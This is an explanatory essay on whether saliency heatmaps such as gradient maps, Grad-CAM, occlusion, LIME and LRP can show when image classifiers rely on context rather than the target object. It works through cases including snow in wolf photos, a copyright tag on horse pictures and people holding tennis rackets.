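# Whether heatmap explanations can tell context reliance from object reliance in image classifiers

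## What a heatmap measures and what it means to rely on context

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tennis racket" or "polar bear", to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Nobody can tell by inspecting those numbers why a picture received its label, so people use heatmaps to try to explain it. A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, scores each pixel or region of a picture for its importance to one output of the classifier. Software usually lays the heatmap over the picture in colour, with red for the high scores. People often use heatmaps to check whether a classifier has learned to recognise the thing its label names, or only something that tends to appear next to it.

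Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a person holding a tennis racket "tennis racket". The racket is the target object, the thing the class label names, and everything else in the picture, such as the person, the court and the fence, is context. Somebody is usually holding the racket in such photographs, so a network could do well by detecting people or a certain arm posture. The question is whether the classifier would still answer "tennis racket" without the person. A heatmap might highlight the racket's strings, but whether that answers the question depends on what the heatmap measures, and the common methods measure quite different things. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has never agreed on what the maps are for. In their example, highlighted fur texture may help explain why a dog was labelled "husky" and not "shih-tzu"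 without explaining why it was labelled "dog" and not "cat".

### The class score and four ways to map it

A classifier computes a number for each class, the class score, which is higher the more strongly the network's features support that class. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The probability of "tennis racket" can therefore rise just because the score of "tennis ball" has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this as their reason for using raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Here, S(x) denotes the raw score of one class on an image x.

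Simonyan and colleagues also introduced the gradient map. They start from an easy case. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels. To make the map, one runs the image through the network, computes that derivative in a single backward pass, and keeps for each pixel p the largest absolute value among its colour channels:

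M(p) = max over colour channels of |∂S/∂x(p)|

The map shows how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount, which is different from showing what in the picture supports the label. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) objects that, for an image of a car, the derivatives indicate what would make the image more or less car-like, but not what in the existing image is evidence of a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster partly hidden among yellow flowers. The map can highlight the flowers because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

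Derivatives can also be zero for a cue that matters a great deal. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a unit whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. Once the sum exceeds 1, small changes to either input don't affect the output, so both derivatives are zero. The map then shows both inputs as unimportant, although switching both off would reduce the output to zero.

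Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer computes a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers in which every cell belongs to a location in the image. One map might respond to mesh patterns, another to hands. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the layer.
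2. Average the derivatives over each feature map, which yields one weight per map: α(k) = average over cells (i, j) of ∂S/∂A(k, i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ over k of α(k) · A(k, i, j)).
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM thus shows where in the image the network found features that, averaged over the whole grid, raise this class's score. The third step removes anything that counts against the class. The map is also coarse: in VGG and AlexNet, two older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. For an input 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across, which may well be wider than the handle of a racket.

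One common type of network averages its last feature maps and then applies a single linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) explains that the class score in such a network equals the average of the scores the linear layer would assign to each cell on its own. Before negative values are removed, the heatmap therefore shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the score, apart from a constant. It doesn't show how much each pixel contributes, because each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, extends well beyond the cell's own block.

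Occlusion is the most literal of the four methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output for each position of the square. In terms of the score,

O(p) = S(x) − S(x with a grey square over p)

though they plotted the probability of the correct class. The map shows how much the classifier's output falls when one patch disappears and everything else stays. In their first example, a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball remained visible the top label became "tennis ball". The limitation lies in the size of the square. One that is smaller than the person holding the racket never takes the person away, and the remaining arm or leg may be enough to keep the score where it was.

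Since occlusion measures real changes in output, Selvaraju and colleagues used it to evaluate Grad-CAM. They compared the two methods on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means that both rank the regions identically and 0 means no relation. Three other methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, which they present as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It probably is, but 0.254 is weak agreement, and a reader who uses a Grad-CAM map instead of occlusion to predict the effect of removing a region will often be wrong.

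LIME covers many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and produce many copies with a random selection of the patches greyed out. They run the classifier on every copy. Then they fit a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's probability f(z) for a copy z from a list z′ of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, choosing the weights w to minimise

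Σ over copies of π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where π(z) shrinks as a copy departs further from the original. A separate step limits the explanation to a fixed number of patches, and the display shows those with positive weight. The weight of a patch estimates how much its visibility adds to the probability, averaged over copies in which other patches are missing too. One of their photographs shows a Labrador and an acoustic guitar, which Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32. The patches in the explanation included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

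Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits on what LIME can express. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of visible and hidden patches can explain the label, because the sepia is everywhere. And if the output depends on combinations of patches even close to the original image, a linear model may fit it badly. For example, if a classifier needs to see the hand and the racket together, the linear model has to divide their joint effect between two separate patches. LIME is also slow. Explaining an Inception prediction took about ten minutes on a laptop in 2016, while a gradient map takes one backward pass, which partly explains why gradient methods became so common.

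### Four versions of the photograph

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) illustrate the problem of context with polar bears in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Suppose that "polar bear" is the only class in a collection whose pictures contain snow. A classifier could then reach perfect accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring bears. To find out whether a classifier does this, they suggest either testing it on separate pictures of only snow and only a bear, or computing a heatmap for an ordinary picture of a bear in snow. The heatmap takes far less work, but it is less obvious whether it can replace the test on separate pictures.

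The separate pictures give the clearest definition of what it means to rely on something. For the racket photograph there are four versions to consider: one with both the racket and its context, one with the object only, one with the context only, and one with neither. Two differences between their scores define the quantities at issue:

object reliance = S(both) − S(context only)

context reliance = S(both) − S(object only)

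Object reliance is how much the score changes when we remove only the racket, and context reliance is how much it changes when we remove only the context. "Context" can also mean one specific part of the surroundings, such as the person, in which case the court and the fence stay in all four versions.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, sort a whole collection of photographs in the same way, into sets called Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither. They move an image from one set to another by removing an object from it, and they count changed predictions instead of subtracting scores. In their racket classifier, removing the people changed the prediction 63% of the time.

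Removing part of an image means putting something in its place, and the replacement may carry information of its own. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a removed region painted green, which the classifier may treat as grass, raising the scores of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Blurring introduces less information, but it leaves a seashore or a mountain range much as it was. The version with neither object nor context is useful partly because it shows how the classifier scores the filler alone.

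Karjauv ran something close to the two middle versions on five classifiers for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One copy of each image had everything outside the object's bounding box covered, another had everything inside it covered, and a label was read off for every cell of the network's final grid. Covering the surroundings changed the share of object cells with the correct label by less than two percentage points in every model. When the object was covered, at least one background cell still had the correct label in 24.6% to 37.9% of images, depending on the model. This is a weak test, because one correct cell does not mean that the classifier as a whole would still give that label. The figures suggest that in these networks the object is usually enough to produce the correct label in the cells it occupies, and that in a sizeable minority of images the surroundings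 provide some evidence for the label without the object.

### Cues the answer needs and cues that suffice

A cue is any part or property of the image that the classifier may use as evidence. Removing a cue tests whether it is necessary for the classifier's answer, and showing it alone tests whether it is sufficient. Dabkowski and Gal use these ideas to define two regions that a heatmap could outline. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that by itself allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one.

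The smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region can look very different on the same photograph. In the paper's example, a picture of seals, the smallest sufficient region shows only part of one seal's face with its whiskers. A person would have trouble recognising it, yet the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals in the picture, since the classifier doesn't need any one face while another seal remains in view.

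A racket and a person can be related in the same way. The scores below come from four imaginary classifiers that answer "tennis racket" whenever the score is above 5.

| What the classifier responds to | Both | Racket only | Person only | Neither | Object reliance | Context reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racket | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| The person | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Racket and person together | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
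| Racket or person, whichever is there | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four classifiers give the original photograph the same score, so no amount of testing on similar photographs would tell them apart. The classifier that responds to racket and person together needs both cues. Its reliances add up to 16, although its score is 10, because most of the score comes from an interaction that occurs only when both cues are present. For the classifier in the last row, either cue is enough. Removing the person lowers its score by only one point, so someone who tested only that would conclude that the person hardly matters. Yet this classifier would label a person with empty hands "tennis racket". Only a comparison of the person-only version, which scores 9, with the empty one, which scores 0, reveals that mistake.

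In these cases, the heatmap also depends heavily on the method that drew it. An occlusion map with squares big enough to hide each cue whole would be hot on both racket and person for the classifier that needs them together, and nearly blank for the one that can use either alone. A gradient map could also be blank in the second case if the score has reached its ceiling. Dabkowski and Gal's method trains a second network to draw a region that does well on both definitions, preserving the label when shown and changing it when removed. This is sensible if the goal is an informative outline, but a reader of the finished map cannot tell whether a highlighted part is necessary for the label or sufficient for it.

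### When context is fair evidence

If the four versions show that a classifier relies heavily on the person, that is not necessarily a defect. In a wide shot of a match, the racket may be an edge-on blur a few pixels across, and a human viewer would identify it largely from the player's stance. Context is legitimate evidence when its connection with the object holds in the situations where people will use the classifier. If it predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, relying on it is a shortcut.

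Plumb and colleagues build this distinction into their procedure. They call a pattern spurious if it conflicts with what people know about the subject and does not generalise. Their software measures how strongly the classifier depends on each pair of objects, and a person then marks each strong dependence as spurious or valid. They point out that relying on people to find rackets works well on COCO, the photograph collection the classifier learned from, because most of its rackets appear with people. It would work less well on a collection with a different mix. A sports agency sorting tournament pictures might never notice the dependence, while a shop sorting catalogue pictures of rackets on a white background would soon notice it, even though the classifier and its context reliance would be the same in both cases. Judging whether a dependence is spurious therefore has to come after measuring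 it, and requires facts about how the classifier is used that no heatmap contains.

A shortcut may even lie on the target object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 search-engine pictures for each class. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% on their test set. Grad-CAM maps showed heat on faces and hair, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Men made up 78% of the doctor pictures, and women made up 93% of the nurse pictures. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmap was useful because it suggested a hypothesis, which the pattern of errors, the count of the training pictures and the retraining then supported.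 But all the heat was on the person, who is the target object in both classes, so checking only whether the heat fell on the object or the background would not have revealed the shortcut.

### Two inferences from heat to reliance

Heat on the object does not establish that the context did not matter, but this is one of two inferences people tend to make when they consult a heatmap about context. It has a respectable origin in the work of Simonyan and colleagues, who expected the pixels with high derivatives to coincide with the object's location. They entered their maps in a 2013 competition for locating objects and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, a good result for a network that had never seen a location label. In the published version of their paper, however, Dabkowski and Gal warn that importance and location are different, since a dog's head is usually enough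 to recognise the dog. Accurate location is also weak evidence of reliance. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to a human eye, until the network was more than 99.99% certain of "airliner" and gave both animals probabilities of practically zero. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted the dog and the cat accurately. The paper counts this as robustness, which is fair if the goal is to find the animals. But the map was useless as a guide to how much the dog contributed to the network's answer, and the usual practice of rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 before display makes matters worse by hiding how large the effect is.

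Showing that a classifier relies on the object does not show whether it also relies on context. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether their model was identifying the object or just using the surroundings. They concluded that it was localising the object because the probability fell when the grey square covered it. The fall shows that the model needed the object, but a classifier that needs both the racket and the person would show the same fall. Context can also enter the network's features at the object's own location, an effect that *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) measured in both convolutional networks and Transformers, the two main designs for image models.

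The other inference is that if the heat is on the context, the context mattered. The rooster among the flowers is one reason to be cautious about this, and *Saliency Maps* gives another. In its example, a VGG-16 network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with probability 0.35. The gradient map for this label marks the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the area of the book. Perhaps the network had learned an odd association between greyhounds and flat rectangular things, or perhaps the Grad-CAM map was wrong. The chapter doesn't decide between these explanations, because there is no ground truth to compare either map with. Running the same network on a copy of the photograph without the book would help settle the question.

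## The husky in the snow and the horse with a copyright tag

The best evidence that heatmaps can expose context reliance comes from two classifiers, one that recognised wolves by the snow around them and one that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite both as popular examples of spurious correlations in image classification. In each case the heatmap highlighted something other than the animal, and there was independent reason to trust the heatmap.

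### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad wolf classifier to test whether explanations from LIME, their patch-based method, would help people spot a shortcut. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, on the output of an early layer of Google's Inception network. Early layers mostly detect edges and colours, which probably made snow easier to learn than the differences between the animals. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

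The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. For the husky in snow, the explanation showed patches of the snowy background. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

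Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

This is a big change, but the study's design leaves some doubt about how much of it was due to LIME. No group looked at the ten photographs a second time without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow because they had another chance to study the two mistakes. The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so we don't know whether the students would have lost trust in a sound classifier too if its explanations had included a few patches of background. The explanations were clearly right about the snow, since the researchers had planted that cue and confirmed its effect on the 60 further photographs. But this shows that people can spot a planted shortcut in a heatmap, which is easier than discovering one that nobody suspects.

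### The tag in the corner

Nobody planted the copyright tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of objects. One was a deep neural network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection and then adapted to the 20 classes. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures small edge patterns all over a picture, condenses their statistics into one long list of numbers, and applies a linear classifier to the list. It computes these statistics for the whole picture and separately for several parts of it, so a pattern that always appears in the same corner can receive a large weight of its own.

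The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures with a horse above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. These scores give no reason to think that the classifiers used different evidence.

To find out, the researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the class score and works backwards through the classifier, one layer at a time. At each step it splits the relevance R(j) of a unit j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

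R(i) = Σ over j of [z(i, j) / Σ over i′ of z(i′, j)] · R(j)

Here z(i, j) is the contribution of unit i to unit j. In the basic version no relevance is lost, so the pixel values add up to the class score. (For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers added a stabilising term that breaks this equality but produced better heatmaps.) Unlike a gradient map, an LRP map divides the class score among the pixels. A region's share need not equal the drop in the score when that region is removed, so LRP is not a removal test.

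For one horse photograph, the network's map marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector map put almost all its heat in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, which came from a single horse-themed picture site. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by largely the same group, reports that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

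The researchers then edited the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse photograph made the Fisher vector classifier miss the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow and tried it with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier's answers were as follows:

| Picture | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | "horse" | not "horse" |
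| Sports car on a meadow | "horse" | not "horse" |

This is nearly the four-version comparison that defines object and context reliance, except that the horse is replaced with a car instead of simply being removed. The classifier's answer depends on the tag whether the picture shows a horse or a car, and swapping the horse for a car makes no difference with or without the tag. The meadow can't explain the change in answer between the two car pictures, since it appears in both. The researchers looked in the corner because of the heatmap, and the edits confirmed that the classifier was relying on the tag there.

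The edits covered only a few example pictures. For the whole test set, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared recall, the share of horse pictures that a classifier finds, between pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher with the tag, while the network's was about the same either way. This supports the results of the edits, but it's weaker evidence, because pictures with a tag may also differ from the others in other ways. The same problem arose with hurdles, whose presence also seemed to affect how well the network found horses. The researchers attribute this to the horse and rider being in mid-jump, not to the hurdle itself, because the network's heatmaps mark the horse and rider. They may well be right, but painting out the hurdles would have tested this better than consulting the heatmaps again.

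### Claims about context without an edit

The evidence about boats in these two papers is weaker. The Fisher vector maps for "boat" mark the water at the bottom of the picture, while the network's maps mark the boat. In several pictures, the Fisher vector map gives negative values to boats in front of the horizon, apparently because they hide the water. If so, painting over such a boat with water should raise the score for "boat", but the researchers don't report testing this. They did try a photograph of a shipwreck on land, which the Fisher vector classifier labelled "aeroplane". This fits their account, but the photograph differs from an ordinary boat picture in more ways than the missing water.

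Bach and colleagues also proposed a number for how much a classifier uses context:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the network, especially for boats and aeroplanes. They concluded that deep networks use the object and not its context to classify images. They inferred this from where the heat fell, and the group's later work on aeroplanes provided a counterexample.

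### Sorting many heatmaps at once

The aeroplane problem came to light through a method for examining heatmaps in bulk. Looking at them one by one is slow, and a few innocent-looking maps prove little, because the shortcut may be missing from those particular pictures. Someone who looked at five horse photographs from PASCAL VOC could easily miss the tag, since most of them don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to inspect only a few groups:

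1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each block of pixels.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and record the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. From this, compute the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a matrix with each map's number of links on its diagonal. (The researchers used a normalised version of L.)
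4. List the eigenvalues of L from the smallest up. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually have some links, so the first few eigenvalues are close to zero and a sudden jump follows. The position of the jump suggests how many groups there are.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what the maps in each have in common.

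This sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other equipment, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide pictures. The same procedure applied to the photographs themselves sorted them only by layout and colour. The tag produced two groups because SpRAy compares where the heat lies, so the same cue in a different position counts as a different strategy. A cue that moves from picture to picture would presumably be harder to find this way.

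The network's aeroplane heatmaps also fell into distinct groups, and in one group the heat lay along the borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the short sides by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the finding.

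This seems to be the same network that had appeared to ignore context four years earlier, since its scores in the two papers are identical for every class. In the earlier paper, "aeroplane" was among the classes with the lowest ratio of outside to inside relevance. Evidently, a network can have a low average ratio and still use a context shortcut.

It is less clear how well SpRAy works beyond such cases. Delzer and Bender tested it while comparing several methods for repairing classifiers that have learned a shortcut. Most of these methods need labels that mark which images contain the misleading cue. SpRAy can supply them, and Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand. They used five image collections and deliberately made the conditions hard. Four of the collections had only 800 training images each, and the cue and class were so strongly linked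 that the smallest groups, where the link fails, contained just 8 images. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex cues and with such severe imbalance.

Two of the collections use the same photographs of celebrities with different misleading cues. In one, the classifier had to recognise smiling, and a watermark in the lower right corner was usually more opaque on the smiling faces. The published heatmaps clearly mark the watermark. In the other, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and the cue was the person's gender. SpRAy gave poorer results there. Delzer and Bender explain that gender shows in many small features, such as beard, chin, eyebrows and makeup, so the heatmaps don't fall into clear groups.

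A third collection contains tissue images from two hospitals, with one hospital's images tinted pinker and the other's more purple. The tint covers the same pixels as the tissue the classifier is supposed to examine. For overlapping cues like these, the two researchers suggest running SpRAy on relevance values from deeper layers, where the network may represent the cues separately. This might help, but people can't read those values as a picture, so it loses the appeal of a heatmap.

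These results don't undermine the discovery of the horse tag, because SpRAy only has to produce one odd-looking group that makes somebody curious enough to investigate. Repairing a classifier, though, requires SpRAy to assign most images to the right group, including the rare ones.

### What made the snow and the tag easy to find

A person could name the snow, the tag and the padding on sight. Each occupied an area separate from the animal or aeroplane, so heat on the cue could not be mistaken for heat on the object. The tag was very compact, and snow, though it covers more of a picture, still forms connected patches. The researchers also had a way to check each case without the heatmap, since they had planted the snow themselves, edited the tag in and out, and changed the padding.

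In the fifth collection in Delzer and Bender's study, the cue has no separate region of the image. The collection contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier must sort into an early and a growing stage. The proper criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a classifier can use size as a shortcut. A heatmap would probably mark the follicle whether the classifier used layers or size. The person with the racket falls somewhere between a cue with its own region and one without. People are easy to identify, but they are large, they touch the object, and they may be fair evidence for it.

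In every successful case, the researchers saw heat on something suspicious and then confirmed that it mattered. None of these cases shows that heatmaps that look fine can rule out context reliance, and the aeroplane padding suggests that they can't.

### Choosing and predicting with a map in hand

The students in the husky study had to name a cue. Someone who wants to use a classifier also has to decide whether it is better than the alternatives and predict how it will behave on new pictures. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether heatmaps help people with machine learning experience with these two tasks.

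One network learned to detect trains and buses from 3,400 correctly labelled pictures. A second learned from 3,400 pictures in which the supposed trains and buses were really cars, vans and trucks, so it learned to detect the wrong vehicles. In the model selection task, participants studied 32 example pictures with both networks' answers and then judged, for 12 new pictures, which network was more likely to be right. The counterfactual simulation task used only the correctly trained network. After 32 examples, participants saw 12 pictures with the network's answer, each next to a copy with a blurred rectangle, and predicted whether the blur would change the answer. The rectangle was randomly placed and was 60% as wide and 60% as high as the picture.

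Some participants saw no heatmaps. Others saw maps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Another group saw an "oracle" map, which the researchers drew by simple rules so that most pictures with the same correct answer had the same highlighting pattern. They intended it as an approximate upper limit on how much any heatmap could help. Participants saw the maps either during the examples only or during both the examples and the questions. The table gives the average accuracy with its 95% confidence interval. Guessing would score 50% on average in either task.

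| Heatmap | Shown during | Model selection | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 65.3% ± 12.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 63.1% ± 10.4 |
| Oracle | Examples | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 54.2% ± 11.6 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and questions | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and questions | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
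| Oracle | Examples and questions | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.0083, which they set to account for making several comparisons. The closest was the drop to 48.9% among people who had SmoothGrad maps during the questions (p = 0.010). The study's strongest hint of an effect is therefore that a heatmap made people worse at choosing between the networks.

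Participants also described in their own words how the networks behaved. In the selection task, 41.7% of those with oracle maps mentioned the false alarms on cars, the main difference between the two networks, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blur task, the most useful pattern was that the network's answer never changed for pictures in which it had found no train or bus. Without maps, 83.3% of participants mentioned this, compared with 33.3% with oracle maps and 12.5% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps wrote that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". In these figures, only the oracle maps in the selection task helped people describe the models more accurately, although Im and colleagues say in their summary that explanations did so.

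The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small benefits, but the lack of significant improvement doesn't rule out quite large ones either, because the intervals are wide. In the selection task, a rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of showing SmoothGrad maps during the examples between a loss of about 1 percentage point and a gain of about 25. People also didn't measurably benefit from the oracle map, which was designed to reveal the answer, so we can't tell from the study whether the Grad-CAM maps lacked the necessary information or the participants failed to use it. Participants described reading the oracle maps in widely different ways, which suggests that difficulty reading the maps was at least part of the problem.

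The study also did not involve a context shortcut. The bad network responded to the wrong vehicles rather than to the surroundings of the right ones, and Im and colleagues list spurious correlations among the settings they did not test. The blur task comes closest to the problem of context, since people had to predict the outcome of something like a removal test, although a random blurred rectangle may cover the object, the context or parts of both. People with Grad-CAM maps scored 58.3% or 63.1% on this task, not far above guessing.

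People have made good choices with explanations when the suspicious cue was obvious. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, after showing them the words each classifier relied on. One classifier scored higher on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers were good at picking the classifier that did better on the new pages, though no group made the choice without explanations. The classifier that did worse on those pages relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A reader can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the classifier, as with a copyright tag on a picture of a horse.

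## The tennis racket and the person

The snow and the copyright tag both showed up in heatmaps, but the heatmap for the tennis racket classifier looked reassuring even though the network depended on the person. Plumb and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, that already had general training on photographs. They trained it further on COCO to report which kinds of object a picture contains.

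One example is a photograph of a tennis player, shown with a gradient map. The map seems to highlight the racket and the court, so a user might conclude that the network ignores the person. When the researchers removed the person from the photograph, the network no longer detected the racket, although it was still there. When they removed the racket and kept the person, the network still detected a racket. For this photograph, the network's prediction depended on the person and not on the racket, which is nearly the opposite of what the map suggests.

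### Counting changed predictions

Plumb and colleagues object to heatmaps partly because they take so much work to use. Someone has to look at the map for each photograph, guess what it means, and then decide whether the guesses add up to a pattern. Their own method, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and Repair), counts changed predictions instead. For rackets and people it works like this:

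1. Take the training photographs that contain both a racket and a person.
2. Cover the bounding box of every person with plain grey, but leave the racket uncovered where it overlaps the box.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on the edited copy, and note whether its answer about the racket changes.
4. Divide the number of changed answers by the number of photographs.

The result for this pair is 63%. One could also paste people into photographs of rackets without people, but the researchers found that removing objects tends to produce more natural-looking pictures. COCO also has only 34 photographs of a racket without a person.

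SPIRE repeats the count for other pairs of objects and sorts the results. About 2,700 pairs appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. For 29 of these pairs, hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. The network relied on people to detect frisbees and neckties, on dining tables to detect forks, and on sheep to detect dogs.

The researchers also checked the racket result on unedited photographs. The network found 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without people. The researchers call this difference of 45.4 percentage points the recall gap.

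How often two objects appear together is a poor guide to what a network has learned, so it isn't enough to know that 99% of COCO's racket photographs include a person, against 54% of all its photographs. In a separate experiment, the researchers built training sets for 13 pairs of objects and varied how strongly the two objects were correlated. For 5 of the pairs, accuracy on a balanced mix of photographs hardly fell even when the correlation was almost perfect, so those networks apparently didn't rely on it. Conversely, the 29 pairs include toothbrushes and people, although people are no more common in toothbrush photographs than in the rest of COCO.

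### Often needed, rarely sufficient

SPIRE's count tests whether the person is necessary for the network to detect a racket. To test whether a person is sufficient, Plumb and colleagues compared the network's accuracy on photographs that have people but no racket with its accuracy on photographs that have neither. The difference, which they call the hallucination gap, was only 0.5 percentage points. The network almost never reports a racket just because a person is present, but it often misses a racket when no person is there. It therefore uses the person more as a condition for recognizing a racket than as a substitute for one.

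The small gap still causes a good share of the network's mistakes, because photographs of people without rackets are common. In 10,000 photographs with COCO's proportions, about 300 would contain a racket, nearly all of them with a person, and the network would miss roughly 42. About 5,100 would contain a person and no racket. At an error rate of 0.5%, those would produce about 26 false alarms, or 38% of all the errors. This rough estimate is close to the 40% or so that Plumb and colleagues report.

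The 0.5-point hallucination gap for "person" is an average over everyone in COCO, including people at desks and on beaches. It doesn't measure how the network treats tennis players with empty hands, and for them the false alarm rate may be far higher. The player in the edited photograph was on a court, probably in a pose that goes with holding a racket, which could explain the false alarm even though a person is so rarely enough for the network to report a racket.

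The context was closer to sufficient for another of their classifiers, which had to decide whether a photograph showed a runway or a street. Hiding the airplanes changed its answer for 50.7% of runway photographs. The table gives its accuracy on unedited photographs before and after the researchers retrained it with edited pictures that weakened the link between runways and airplanes.

| Photograph | Original classifier | After retraining |
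|---|---|---|
| Runway with airplane | 89.3% | 67.7% |
| Runway without airplane | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| Street with airplane | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Street without airplane | 100.0% | 100.0% |

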